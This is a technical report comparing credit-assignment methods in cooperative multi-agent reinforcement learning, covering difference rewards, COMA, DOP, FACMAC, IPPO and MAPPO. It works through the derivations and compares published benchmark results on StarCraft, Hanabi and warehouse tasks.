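Credit assignment is hard because a shared reward combines the effects of every agent's actions. Suppose each agent in a team adds 1 to the reward when it does its job, and each independently does its job half the time. An agent's own choice changes the reward by 1. In a team of ten, the other nine agents' choices add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. In a team of a hundred, the standard deviation is about 5, and an agent needs about eleven times as many samples to learn that doing its job raises the reward. Until then, it often receives a high reward without doing its job, because enough of the others did theirs.

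A centralised critic does not divide credit among agents on its own. If every actor learns from the same team-wide temporal-difference error, that error does not separate one agent's contribution from another's.

### Difference rewards

The usual remedy is older than deep learning. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, score each agent by the team's result minus a term that the agent cannot influence. In its simplest form, this difference reward is

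$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{a}) - r(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)),$$

where $c_i$ is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing, that replaces agent $i$'s real one. The second term is the same whatever agent $i$ does, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises the team reward by the same amount. If the default in the example above is to idle, $D_i$ is 1 for an agent that works and 0 for one that does not, however large the team is. Tumer and Wolpert call this the wonderful life utility. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* likens it to the change in the world's score if the agent "had never existed". A variant named the aristocrat utility replaces the default action with an average over the agent's possible actions.

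Tumer and Wolpert tested these scores on a problem in which each of 100 agents controlled one faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a group. The aim was to choose devices whose errors cancelled out. Agents that learned from the team score did worse than a simple greedy search. Agents that learned from the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 agents they beat the search by a factor of about twenty.

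The drawback is that the environment returns the reward only for the actions the agents took, so computing the second term means rerunning a simulator for every agent at every step and choosing a sensible default action. *Look Back* (2026) counts the reward evaluations needed on a task with a single decision. With $K$ agents, each episode takes $1 + K$ evaluations for difference rewards and $1 + 20K$ for a simulator-based version of COMA, which averages over many alternative actions. For 60 agents, that is 61 evaluations against 1,201. In many settings, including StarCraft, the environment can't be reset to an exact earlier state, so the calculation is impossible.

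### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), the method of Foerster and colleagues, gets the comparison from a critic instead of a simulator. One centralised critic serves the whole team and estimates $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the team's return after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. Agent $i$'s advantage is

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'|h_i) \, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')).$$

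The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the return the critic predicts if agent $i$ redraws its action from its own policy while the other agents keep the same actions. This is the aristocrat utility with $Q$ in place of the immediate reward, so it also includes later rewards. Computing it requires no default action or extra simulation.

Suppose two units face an enemy and each attacks or retreats with probability 0.5. The critic's value is 10 if both attack, 2 if only unit 1 attacks, 6 if only unit 2 attacks and 0 if both retreat. The average is 4.5, so an ordinary advantage would subtract 4.5 from the critic's value for both units.

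| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | $Q$ | Ordinary advantage, both units | COMA, unit 1 | COMA, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attacks | 10 | +5.5 | +2 | +4 |
| Attacks | Retreats | 2 | −2.5 | +1 | −4 |
| Retreats | Attacks | 6 | +1.5 | −2 | +3 |
| Retreats | Retreats | 0 | −4.5 | −1 | −3 |

Attacking is always better for unit 1, but in the second row the ordinary advantage discourages it because unit 2 retreated. COMA holds unit 2's retreat fixed and compares the value 2 with the average of 2 and 0, which gives unit 1 an advantage of +1. Unit 2 gets −4, because attacking would have raised the value to 10. COMA's advantages have the right sign for both units in all four rows.

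Subtracting this baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason as in the single-agent case. The baseline, $b_i(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$, depends on the other agents' actions but not on agent $i$'s own. Fix the state, the histories and the others' actions. Averaged over agent $i$'s action, the baseline's contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i|h_i) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i) \, b_i = b_i \, \nabla_\theta \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i|h_i) = b_i \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

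This holds for every choice of the others' actions, so it holds on average over them. It relies on the agents acting independently given their histories, because otherwise the others' actions would carry information about agent $i$'s. In the table, if unit 1 has one parameter, as in the two-action example at the start of the report, its average gradient is likewise 0.75 with either advantage. Only the scatter of single updates differs, and which baseline reduces it most is a separate question.

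The remaining term is the ordinary policy gradient for the joint policy. Foerster and colleagues therefore conclude that COMA converges to a local optimum under the standard assumptions for single-agent actor-critic methods, such as the critic learning sufficiently faster than the actors.

COMA's critic takes the state, agent $i$'s observation and the other agents' actions as input, and has one output for each of agent $i$'s actions. One pass through the network gives all the values the baseline needs, and the baseline is their average weighted by the policy's probabilities. A network with one output for every joint action would be too large to train. Since the team shares one critic, a single batch can cover all the agents.

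### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the original StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit and the game's scripted AI controlling an identical enemy team. The four maps had three marines a side (3m), five marines (5m), five wraiths (5w), which are aircraft, or two dragoons and three zealots (2d_3z). An agent could see only as far as its weapon's range and could not use the game's built-in command that moves a unit into range and then fires. These limits made the task much harder. A hand-written rule that concentrates fire on one enemy at a time won 98% of 5m battles with a full view and 66% with the limited one.

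All agents received the same reward: the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, plus bonuses for kills and victory. Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with four alternatives. Two used decentralised critics, one estimating $V$ and the other $Q$, each from a single agent's history. "Central-V" used a centralised critic to estimate $V(s)$ and trained every actor on its temporal-difference error. "Central-QV" learned both $Q$ and $V$ centrally and subtracted $V$, so it differed from COMA only in the baseline. They trained each method 35 times, and the table gives mean win percentages at the end of training.

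| Map | Decentralised V | Decentralised Q | Central-V | Central-QV | COMA | Best COMA run | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 98 | 35 |
| 5m | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 95 | 66 |
| 5w | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 98 | 70 |
| 2d_3z | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 65 | 63 |

Most of the improvement came from centralising the critic. Central-QV beat the better of the two decentralised critics by 8 to 27 percentage points, and the counterfactual baseline added another 4 to 10. The baseline gave the larger gain only on 5m, the map on which Foerster and colleagues tuned the settings. On 3m, the confidence intervals of COMA and both central methods overlap.

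COMA also trained more steadily than central-V. As an agent's policy settles on one action, the baseline approaches that action's value, so the advantage and the updates shrink towards zero. But on 2d_3z, the average COMA team did worse than the hand-written rule.

Foerster and colleagues compared their best runs with two published controllers that saw the whole map and commanded every unit centrally. On 5w, COMA's best run won 98% of games, while the controllers won 70% and 74%. On 2d_3z, however, COMA's best run won only 65%, while the stronger controller won 90%. Comparing best runs favours COMA because its results vary so much from run to run.

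### COMA in later comparisons

COMA has not kept this lead. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 battles in StarCraft II that became the field's standard test. Independent Q-learning, QMIX and VDN, which adds up one $Q$ per agent, all beat COMA by a significant margin. COMA did poorly on four of the five maps in the easy group. The researchers attribute this to COMA's need for fresh data, since the other three methods reuse old episodes from a replay buffer.

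That cannot be the whole explanation. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) gave methods that need fresh data ten times as many steps to compensate. COMA did badly there too, according to *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025). Zhao and Xie's own comparison is more direct, because they ran several methods in one training framework and changed little except the advantage formula. On 11 StarCraft II maps, agents trained with COMA's advantage won between 0% and 7% of battles, while agents trained with MAPPO's, which subtracts $V(s)$ for every agent, won between 40% and 99.5%.

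The 2017 ranking of COMA above central-V has also reversed outside StarCraft. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks without enemies. On seven foraging tasks, in which agents must collect food together, COMA never scored above 0.03, while MAA2C, essentially central-V under a newer name, scored at least 0.52 on six of them. COMA was competitive on a task in which agents spread out over landmarks. Both algorithms used a library's default settings, so tuning might narrow the foraging gap, though it is very large.

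*HLSMAC* (2025) adds little evidence against COMA. COMA scored zero on ten of the benchmark's 12 StarCraft II scenarios, but independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX also scored zero on six of those ten.

It is not clear why COMA fails so badly. Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, point to the difficulty of learning a joint $Q$-function. COMA's advantage is a difference between outputs of the same network, most of them for actions the agent did not take, so errors in those outputs directly affect the actor's update. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, instead takes differences of the reward function, or of a learned model of it if the function is unknown. Zhao and Xie cite another suggestion, that COMA suffers from relative overgeneralisation, a problem known from game theory in which agents come to prefer worse actions.

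### DOP: a weighted sum of critics

Other researchers kept the centralised critic and changed its structure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients*, argue that a single joint critic lets one agent's mistakes disrupt another's learning. If the other agents act badly, the joint value is low even when agent $i$ chooses well, so agent $i$ may abandon the right action, which in turn lowers the value for everyone else.

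Their method, DOP, builds the joint value from one critic per agent:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i k_i(\mathbf{h}) \, Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad k_i \geq 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of all agents' histories, and learned networks produce the weights $k_i$ and the offset $b$. No agent has a reward of its own. The critics learn together from the team reward, which trains their weighted sum. If this $Q$ goes into COMA's advantage, the other agents' terms appear in both halves and cancel, which leaves

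$$A_i = k_i(\mathbf{h}) \left[ Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'|h_i) \, Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i') \right].$$

Agent $i$'s update no longer depends on what the others did in that sample. In the two-unit example, the closest weighted sum to the values 10, 2, 6 and 0 is 9.5, 2.5, 6.5 and −0.5. Every value is wrong by 0.5, but unit 1's advantage is now +1.5 whenever it attacks and −1.5 whenever it retreats. Its average gradient is still 0.75. Wang and colleagues prove a general version for policies and critics stored as tables. Each agent's critic ranks its actions correctly on average over the others' behaviour, so small updates improve the joint policy even though the values are inexact.

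A one-step game in which three agents each have 14 actions illustrates the trade-off. The team earns 10 if the agents choose actions 1, 5 and 9 respectively, and −10 otherwise. While the other two choose at random, the right action is worth about −9.9 to an agent and any wrong one −10, so each agent has to learn from a difference of only about 0.1. DOP's value estimates were less accurate than those of COMA and MADDPG, but its gradients varied far less and it performed better.

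The sum also reduces the computation needed to learn from old data. DOP's correction for outdated policies requires the critic's average over all joint actions. For ten agents with 20 actions each, an ordinary joint critic would have to sum over $20^{10}$ values, about ten trillion, while DOP needs only 200. Wang and colleagues found that DOP clearly beat COMA, VDN and QMIX on SMAC, and they believed it was the first multi-agent policy gradient method to beat the leading value-based ones there. A version trained only on fresh data, which differed from COMA only in the critic's structure, was also more stable. On one map, COMA's policies got worse after two million steps, while this version converged.

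### FACMAC: a mixing network and current actions

A weighted sum cannot express every way in which agents' actions interact. Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, replace it with a neural network $g$ that mixes the per-agent values:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}, s) = g\big(s, \, Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big).$$

In the standard version $g$ is monotonic, as in QMIX, so raising any $Q_i$ never lowers the total. QMIX needs this property because each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, and those choices must also maximise the total. In FACMAC the actors pick the actions, so $g$ need not be monotonic. Amato also describes LICA, which has a similar but unrestricted mixing critic, though it conditions on the true state in a way that can bias the gradient.

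FACMAC's actors are deterministic, like MADDPG's, and learn from a replay buffer. But where MADDPG takes the other agents' actions from the buffer, FACMAC's centralised gradient takes every action from the current policies:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_\theta \boldsymbol{\mu} \; \nabla_{\boldsymbol{\mu}} Q\big(\mathbf{h}, \mu_1(h_1), \dots, \mu_n(h_n), s\big) \right].$$

The buffer supplies only the histories and states. In the earlier example of the two robots and the cart, this corrects the direction of robot 1's update, because the critic's slope is now evaluated at the force robot 2 currently uses. By the chain rule, each actor still follows the critic's slope in its own action, and only the point at which that slope is evaluated has changed. The change is therefore smaller than Peng and colleagues suggest when they describe it as optimising over the whole joint action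 space.

Using the centralised gradient can still matter a great deal. Peng and colleagues built a game in which two agents each choose a number, and the reward rises only along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Everywhere else, the agents receive a penalty that grows with distance from the origin. MADDPG got stuck in a poor solution within 200,000 steps, while MADDPG with the centralised gradient reliably found the best one. In standard MADDPG, the buffer supplies an old action for the other agent, so when one agent moves along the path, the pair leaves it and the critic predicts a penalty.

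FACMAC beat MADDPG on every continuous-control task Peng and colleagues report, including predator-prey and simulated robots with joints divided among several agents. The gap grew with the number of agents. In predator-prey with six and nine agents, FACMAC's predators learned to chase the prey, while MADDPG's mostly chased each other. On SMAC, FACMAC did significantly better than MADDPG on four of six maps and about as well on the other two. On the two hardest maps, FACMAC learned to win consistently, while MADDPG learned nothing useful. FACMAC also beat COMA, central-V and DOP on all six maps.

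Ablations tested FACMAC's factored critic and centralised gradient separately. With MADDPG's gradient, the factored critic did significantly better than MADDPG on both SMAC maps tested. Adding the centralised gradient to MADDPG helped on one of those maps. On the harder one, MMM2, the gradient helped only when the critic was also factored. On a swimming robot, the gradient made no difference with two agents but improved FACMAC with ten. Factoring the critic seems to improve results more dependably, and the centralised gradient matters more as teams grow.

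The monotonic restriction forces each agent to rank its own actions in the same order whatever the others do. This is a problem in a version of predator-prey where two predators near the prey earn 10 and a lone predator loses 1, because whether an agent should touch the prey depends on its partner. Neither FACMAC nor MADDPG learned anything useful there, but FACMAC with an unrestricted mixing network learned to catch the prey. However, the unrestricted version did worse on the harder SMAC maps, so the extra freedom also makes the critic harder to train.

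Zhao and Xie's comparison includes critics modelled on DOP and FACMAC, so the effect of their structure can be separated from that of their off-policy training. Zhao and Xie's own method, MACA, subtracts a learned mixture of three baselines: MAPPO's, COMA's and one that averages over the actions of a group of closely linked agents. The table averages their win percentages over the five maps from SMAC and the six from SMACv2, its more random successor.

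| Maps | COMA | DOP-style sum | FACMAC-style mixing | MAPPO | MACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC (5) | 1 | 54 | 45 | 91 | 97 |
| SMACv2 (6) | 3 | 32 | 44 | 47 | 72 |

Factored critics did far better than COMA here, but on average they did not beat MAPPO, which does not divide the credit. MACA, which mixes COMA's baseline with two others, did beat MAPPO. When Zhao and Xie removed COMA's baseline, MACA's win rate fell from 87% to 78% on one map and from 76% to 62% on another. With only COMA's baseline, MACA won less than 1% of battles on either map.

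## IPPO and MAPPO: the case that simpler critics are enough

MAPPO, which outperformed COMA and the factored critics in Zhao and Xie's comparison, has a centralised critic that estimates how good the current state is for the team, without taking the agents' actions as input. IPPO is even simpler because each agent's critic takes in only that agent's own observations. Both extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent algorithm from 2017, to several agents. They score about the same on most standard benchmarks, and both often match or beat methods with more elaborate critics. This is the best evidence that simple critics are enough, but a centralised critic has little to add on many of those benchmarks.

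### PPO's clipped objective

An ordinary policy gradient is valid only for the policy that collected the data, so the agent takes one step and then needs new data. PPO takes several steps on each batch. It keeps track of how far the policy has moved with the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability when the agent took it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|h)}$$

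For each sampled action with advantage $A$, PPO then tries to increase

$$L = \min\big(\rho A, \; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) \, A\big).$$

The clip function leaves $\rho$ unchanged between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an agent took an action that had a probability of 0.5.

| New probability of the action | $\rho$ | $L$ if $A = +2$ | $L$ if $A = -2$ |
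|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −3.0 |

If the action was better than average, $L$ rises with its probability up to 0.6 and is flat beyond that, so the agent gains nothing by raising it further. If the action was worse than average, $L$ rises as its probability falls to 0.4 and is flat below that. Clipping doesn't flatten $L$ when the probability has moved the wrong way. If a good action's probability has dropped to 0.25, for example, $L$ still slopes upwards and the next step can restore it. The limit is soft, because steps that improve $L$ for other samples can push this action's probability outside the range 0.4 to 0.6.

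With several agents, clipping also slows how quickly each agent's partners change. In the door example, a partner who pushes 20% of the time has no incentive to push more than 24% of the time after a single batch. The value of pushing for the first agent then rises from 0.2 to about 0.24, and the first agent's critic can adjust before the next change.

### One update, two critics

IPPO and MAPPO use the same objective for their actors. The difference lies in the advantage $A$. Both compute it as a weighted sum of temporal-difference errors, a method known as generalised advantage estimation:

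$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

IPPO takes the errors from a critic that has only agent $i$'s history, and MAPPO takes them from a critic that has the state:

$$\delta^{\text{IPPO}}_{i,t} = r_t + \gamma V(h_{i,t+1}) - V(h_{i,t}), \qquad \delta^{\text{MAPPO}}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is the one-step error from the start of this report. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the full sampled return minus $V$, which depends less on the critic's accuracy but varies more. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), who introduced IPPO in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, set $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. With those values, one-step errors of 1, 2 and −1 followed by zeros give an advantage of about 2.0.

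Both critics learn by reducing the same kind of loss, where $\hat{R}$ is the sampled return:

$$\max\left[ (V - \hat{R})^2, \; \big(\text{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - \hat{R}\big)^2 \right]$$

This clips the critic as well. If the old estimate was 1.0 and the return was 2.0, the loss falls from 1 to 0.64 as $V$ rises to 1.2. It then stays at 0.64 as $V$ rises further, so the critic gets no more gradient from this batch. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues print a minimum in place of the maximum. That would let the critic move to 2.0, which contradicts their description, so it is probably a misprint.

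MAPPO's critic averages over the agents' likely actions, so its estimates go out of date as their policies change, just as an independent critic's do. Lowe and colleagues valued MADDPG's critic for avoiding this problem. The problem does less harm in MAPPO than it would in MADDPG, because PPO discards each batch after a few passes. MAPPO's advantage over IPPO must come from information in the state that an individual agent lacks, such as enemies it cannot see. If both critics were exact, the actors' average update would be the same.

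IPPO is usually not fully decentralised. When agents are of the same type, IPPO and MAPPO both normally train one actor and one critic on the whole team's data, so Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, counts IPPO as CTDE. The benchmark results therefore compare two kinds of critic input, with networks shared in both algorithms.

### The first StarCraft results

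Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on SMAC, a set of StarCraft II battles. They compared its median win rates after 10 million steps with those another group had reported for an early version of MAPPO.

| Map | IPPO | Early MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |
| 3m | 100 | 99.9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
| corridor | 80 | 0 |

Results from two groups' code could differ for many reasons, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also used their own code to test IPPO with a critic that took in the full state. This version did substantially worse than IPPO on a selection of hard maps. IPPO also beat QMIX on the three hardest maps in the table.

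They then removed parts of the algorithm to find out why it worked. Without clipping, IPPO is close to the independent actor-critic that COMA had beaten in 2017, and it did poorly on all six maps they tried. Clipping the policy was essential, and clipping the critic helped on some maps. To test whether clipping helped only by making the steps smaller, they also lowered the learning rate of the unclipped version, but this did not close the gap. They suspect clipping blocks the occasional disastrous update that independent learners make when their teammates' policies change.

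This is good evidence that independent actor-critic methods had failed because of their update rule, but weaker evidence that a centralised critic does harm. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues adjusted some of IPPO's settings for each map, including network size, and the state they gave the centralised critic turned out to be a poor input.

### Five choices that decide whether MAPPO works

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) varied five details of MAPPO that papers often mention only in passing, and showed that its results depend heavily on them.

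They found that normalising the critic's targets never hurt and often helped a lot. In cooperative navigation, returns range from below −200 to 0 and shift as the agents improve. MAPPO therefore keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns and trains the critic on the standardised values. If the mean is −100 and the standard deviation 50, a return of −150 becomes −1. MAPPO converts the critic's output back to the original scale before computing advantages.

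The critic's input mattered most on the harder StarCraft maps. Concatenating all the agents' observations, as MADDPG does, worked badly, especially on maps with many agents. The state provided by the game worked better but left out information relevant to individual agents, such as which actions an agent can take and how far away each enemy is. Yu and colleagues therefore added each agent's own observation to the game's state, which gave the critic a separate input for each agent but duplicated some information. This worked well, as did a version with the duplicates removed by hand, which was better on a few maps. They also found that once a unit died, it was best to replace its input with zeros and its ID number, because the critic had few examples of dead units to learn from and estimated their value poorly.

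MAPPO's performance also depended on the number of passes over each batch and on whether the batch was split. Single-agent PPO for continuous control often splits a batch into 32 or 64 parts and makes tens of passes over it. MAPPO did best with 5 or 10 passes on hard tasks and 15 on easy ones. Keeping the batch whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps, while splitting it into four made MAPPO fail on every map in the test.

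Clipping worked best with $\epsilon$ below 0.2, the value that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had used. At 0.05, agents learned more slowly on several maps, but they improved steadily and reached consistently high win rates. Values of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. Yu and colleagues think that few passes over the data and tight clipping help by limiting how much the agents' policies change at each update, but they did not test this explanation directly.

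MAPPO did poorly when the batch was below a critical size. When the batch was well above that size, the agents needed more experience to reach the same performance.

Yu and colleagues ran all these tests on MAPPO, so they do not show how much each choice matters to IPPO. But the results show that a researcher comparing algorithms with single-agent settings from a standard library could wrongly conclude that PPO does not work with several agents.

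### Where the centralised input helped

With these choices, Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO and IPPO with each other and with leading off-policy methods. They tuned MADDPG and QMIX with a search as large as the one for PPO.

MAPPO with the hand-pruned input matched or beat IPPO on all 23 SMAC maps, but its lead was less than four percentage points on 22 of them. The table gives median win rates on six of the hardest maps. The last column comes from a separate test in which every agent had its own actor and critic networks.

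| Map | MAPPO, pruned input | MAPPO, unpruned input | IPPO | QMIX | MAPPO without shared networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 | 44.4 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 13.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 63.3 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 37.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 | not tested |

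The centralised critic clearly helped only on 27m_vs_30m. That map has the largest team, 27 marines, and each marine sees only part of the battle, which may be why the wider view helped. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the unpruned input did about 20 points worse than IPPO, although results there varied widely between runs. Sharing networks made a much larger difference than centralising the critic. On 6h_vs_8z, performance fell by 4 points without the global state and by 77 without shared networks.

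In the particle world that Lowe and colleagues introduced, MAPPO did about as well as QMIX on three cooperative tasks and beat MADDPG on the speaker and listener task. IPPO did slightly worse than MAPPO on the two tasks that involve communication. Centralised information therefore still gave a small benefit in the setting where MADDPG became known, but getting that benefit did not require MADDPG's joint-action critic.

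In six Google Research Football scenarios against scripted opponents, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. However, each player's observation already contains the full state, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm here. The result supports PPO but doesn't show whether a centralised critic helps.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, is the clearest case for the centralised critic. Players see everyone's cards except their own, which they must infer from their teammates' hints and moves. During training, MAPPO's critic also receives the player's own cards as input.

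| Players | MAPPO, average score | IPPO, average score | MAPPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | +0.52 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | +1.05 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | +2.29 |

MAPPO's lead over IPPO roughly doubled with each player after the third. With five players, IPPO also scored below VDN, which reached 21.28. In this game, MAPPO's critic has the information that the actors lack.

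### Comparisons by other groups

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks, with five runs each, and tuned every algorithm on one task per environment. They included independent and centralised (MAA2C) versions of a plain actor-critic method without clipping, so we can compare the effect of the critic with that of the update. The table shows the best average return during training on eight of the tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ from task to task.

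| Task | Plain, independent | Plain, centralised | IPPO | MAPPO | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −12.6 | −10.7 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −13.6 |
| Cooperative navigation | −134.4 | −129.9 | −133.9 | −133.5 | −141.7 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 18.6 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 5.9 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 items | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
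| Small warehouse, 2 robots | 8.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 0.4 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger warehouse, 4 robots | 6.5 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 27.0 | 0.2 |

In the warehouse tasks, robots fetch shelves and each sees only a three-by-three patch of floor. The choice of critic hardly matters with two robots, but with four, MAPPO scored 55% higher than IPPO in the small warehouse and 36% higher in the larger one. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that four robots can block one another in the narrow passages, which two rarely do. In the larger warehouse, adding clipping to the plain independent method tripled its score, while centralising its critic raised the score by only about 60%. On the corridor map, centralising the critic halved the plain method's score.

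MADDPG's poor results are weak evidence against joint-action critics in general. Papoudakis and colleagues blame the Gumbel-Softmax estimator that MADDPG uses for discrete actions. MADDPG also trained on only a tenth as much experience as the PPO methods.

Results on continuous control are more favourable to MADDPG. *BenchMARL* (2023) introduces a software library and checks its code by running its algorithms on three tasks with simulated robots: navigation, sampling and balancing a load. MADDPG, MAPPO and MASAC (a centralised version of another single-agent algorithm) did best overall, ahead of the versions with decentralised critics. Three tasks in one simulator are limited evidence, but they are closer than StarCraft to the problems MADDPG was designed for.

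Studies since 2025 disagree about whether MAPPO outperforms IPPO. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources among the centres of a network, MAPPO finished training with an average reward of −5.68 and IPPO with −17.81. The practical gap was smaller than those rewards suggest, as MAPPO provided 11% more service across the network in the final evaluation, though 31% more at the worst-served centre. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a wider gap, 1.92 for MAPPO against −23.19 for IPPO, after only 5,000 episodes. Letting the independent agents learn their own extra reward signals did not help them. By contrast, in the simulated battles of *TABX* (2026), both algorithms did well in most scenarios and IPPO beat MAPPO in three.

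Few studies tune MADDPG, MAPPO and IPPO equally. Yu and colleagues did so in the particle world, as did Papoudakis and colleagues, except that their algorithms received different amounts of experience. Newer studies tend to leave out one of the three. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) used the same search for IPPO and MAPPO, with five runs per setting, but left out MADDPG. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives MAPPO and MADDPG the same network sizes and learning rates by default. Identical settings can still favour one algorithm. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), the learning rate for IPPO without memory on one communication task is a tenth of MAPPO's.

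Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test IPPO or MADDPG, and found MAPPO among the four most consistent methods they tested. In one layout of Overcooked, a cooking game, however, MAA2C averaged 488 points and MAPPO 0.3, and both have a centralised critic that estimates $V$. The default settings could explain this gap just as well as the difference in update rules.

### What the benchmarks fail to test

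A centralised critic can help only if it has useful information that the agent lacks. Most of the tasks above do not meet that condition. In football every player sees everything, and of the four particle-world tasks that Papoudakis and colleagues used, only the speaker and listener task is partially observable.

SMAC hides enemies outside each unit's sight, but teams can often do well without this information. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the unit's identifying number, so they could not react to anything in the battle. On several maps, including 3s5z, these blind policies did as well as MAPPO policies with normal observations. On all but four maps, the blind policies learned something useful with MAPPO, QMIX or both. The original SMAC battles always start with the same units in the same places, so a team can largely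 win by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. When a policy barely needs its observations, giving the critic more of them adds little. Win rates close to 100% on most maps also leave little room for one method to beat another.

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to fix this. It draws the units and starting positions at random for each battle and gives each type of unit its real sight and attack range. Blind policies failed on every map. MAPPO and IPPO still performed almost identically. This supports simple critics more strongly than the original SMAC results did, though it comes from three runs per algorithm. QMIX generally did a little better than MAPPO and clearly better on two maps, but MAPPO was often still improving when training stopped at 10 million steps.

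Random battles do not guarantee that one agent needs to know what another has seen. Ellis and colleagues argue that hidden information makes a task truly decentralised only if one agent holds a relevant fact that another does not know and cannot infer. They added a harder version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is certain to see it afterwards, so its teammates have to infer the target from that unit's behaviour. QMIX and MAPPO both struggled on this version, but the researchers did not run IPPO on it, so the test that might best separate IPPO's critic from MAPPO's is missing. In Hanabi, which does hide such information, MAPPO outperformed IPPO.

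Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks all have discrete actions and shared rewards, and that nearly all have agents of the same type, which suits a shared network. Rivals in these benchmarks follow scripts or frozen policies, so they don't test whether a simple critic can cope with opponents that learn. Researchers still use IPPO in such settings. For example, *EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to simulate electricity companies that invest for their own profit while a policymaker responds.

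Benchmarks also usually test agents with the teammates they trained with. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) covers a mixed team whose agents later had to work with unfamiliar partners. IPPO did well, which the paper attributes to its teammates changing throughout training, so it could not rely on habits that only one partner would understand. A method that deliberately swapped teammates did about as well but took three times as long to train. In this case, the non-stationarity that centralised critics are meant to reduce may have helped.

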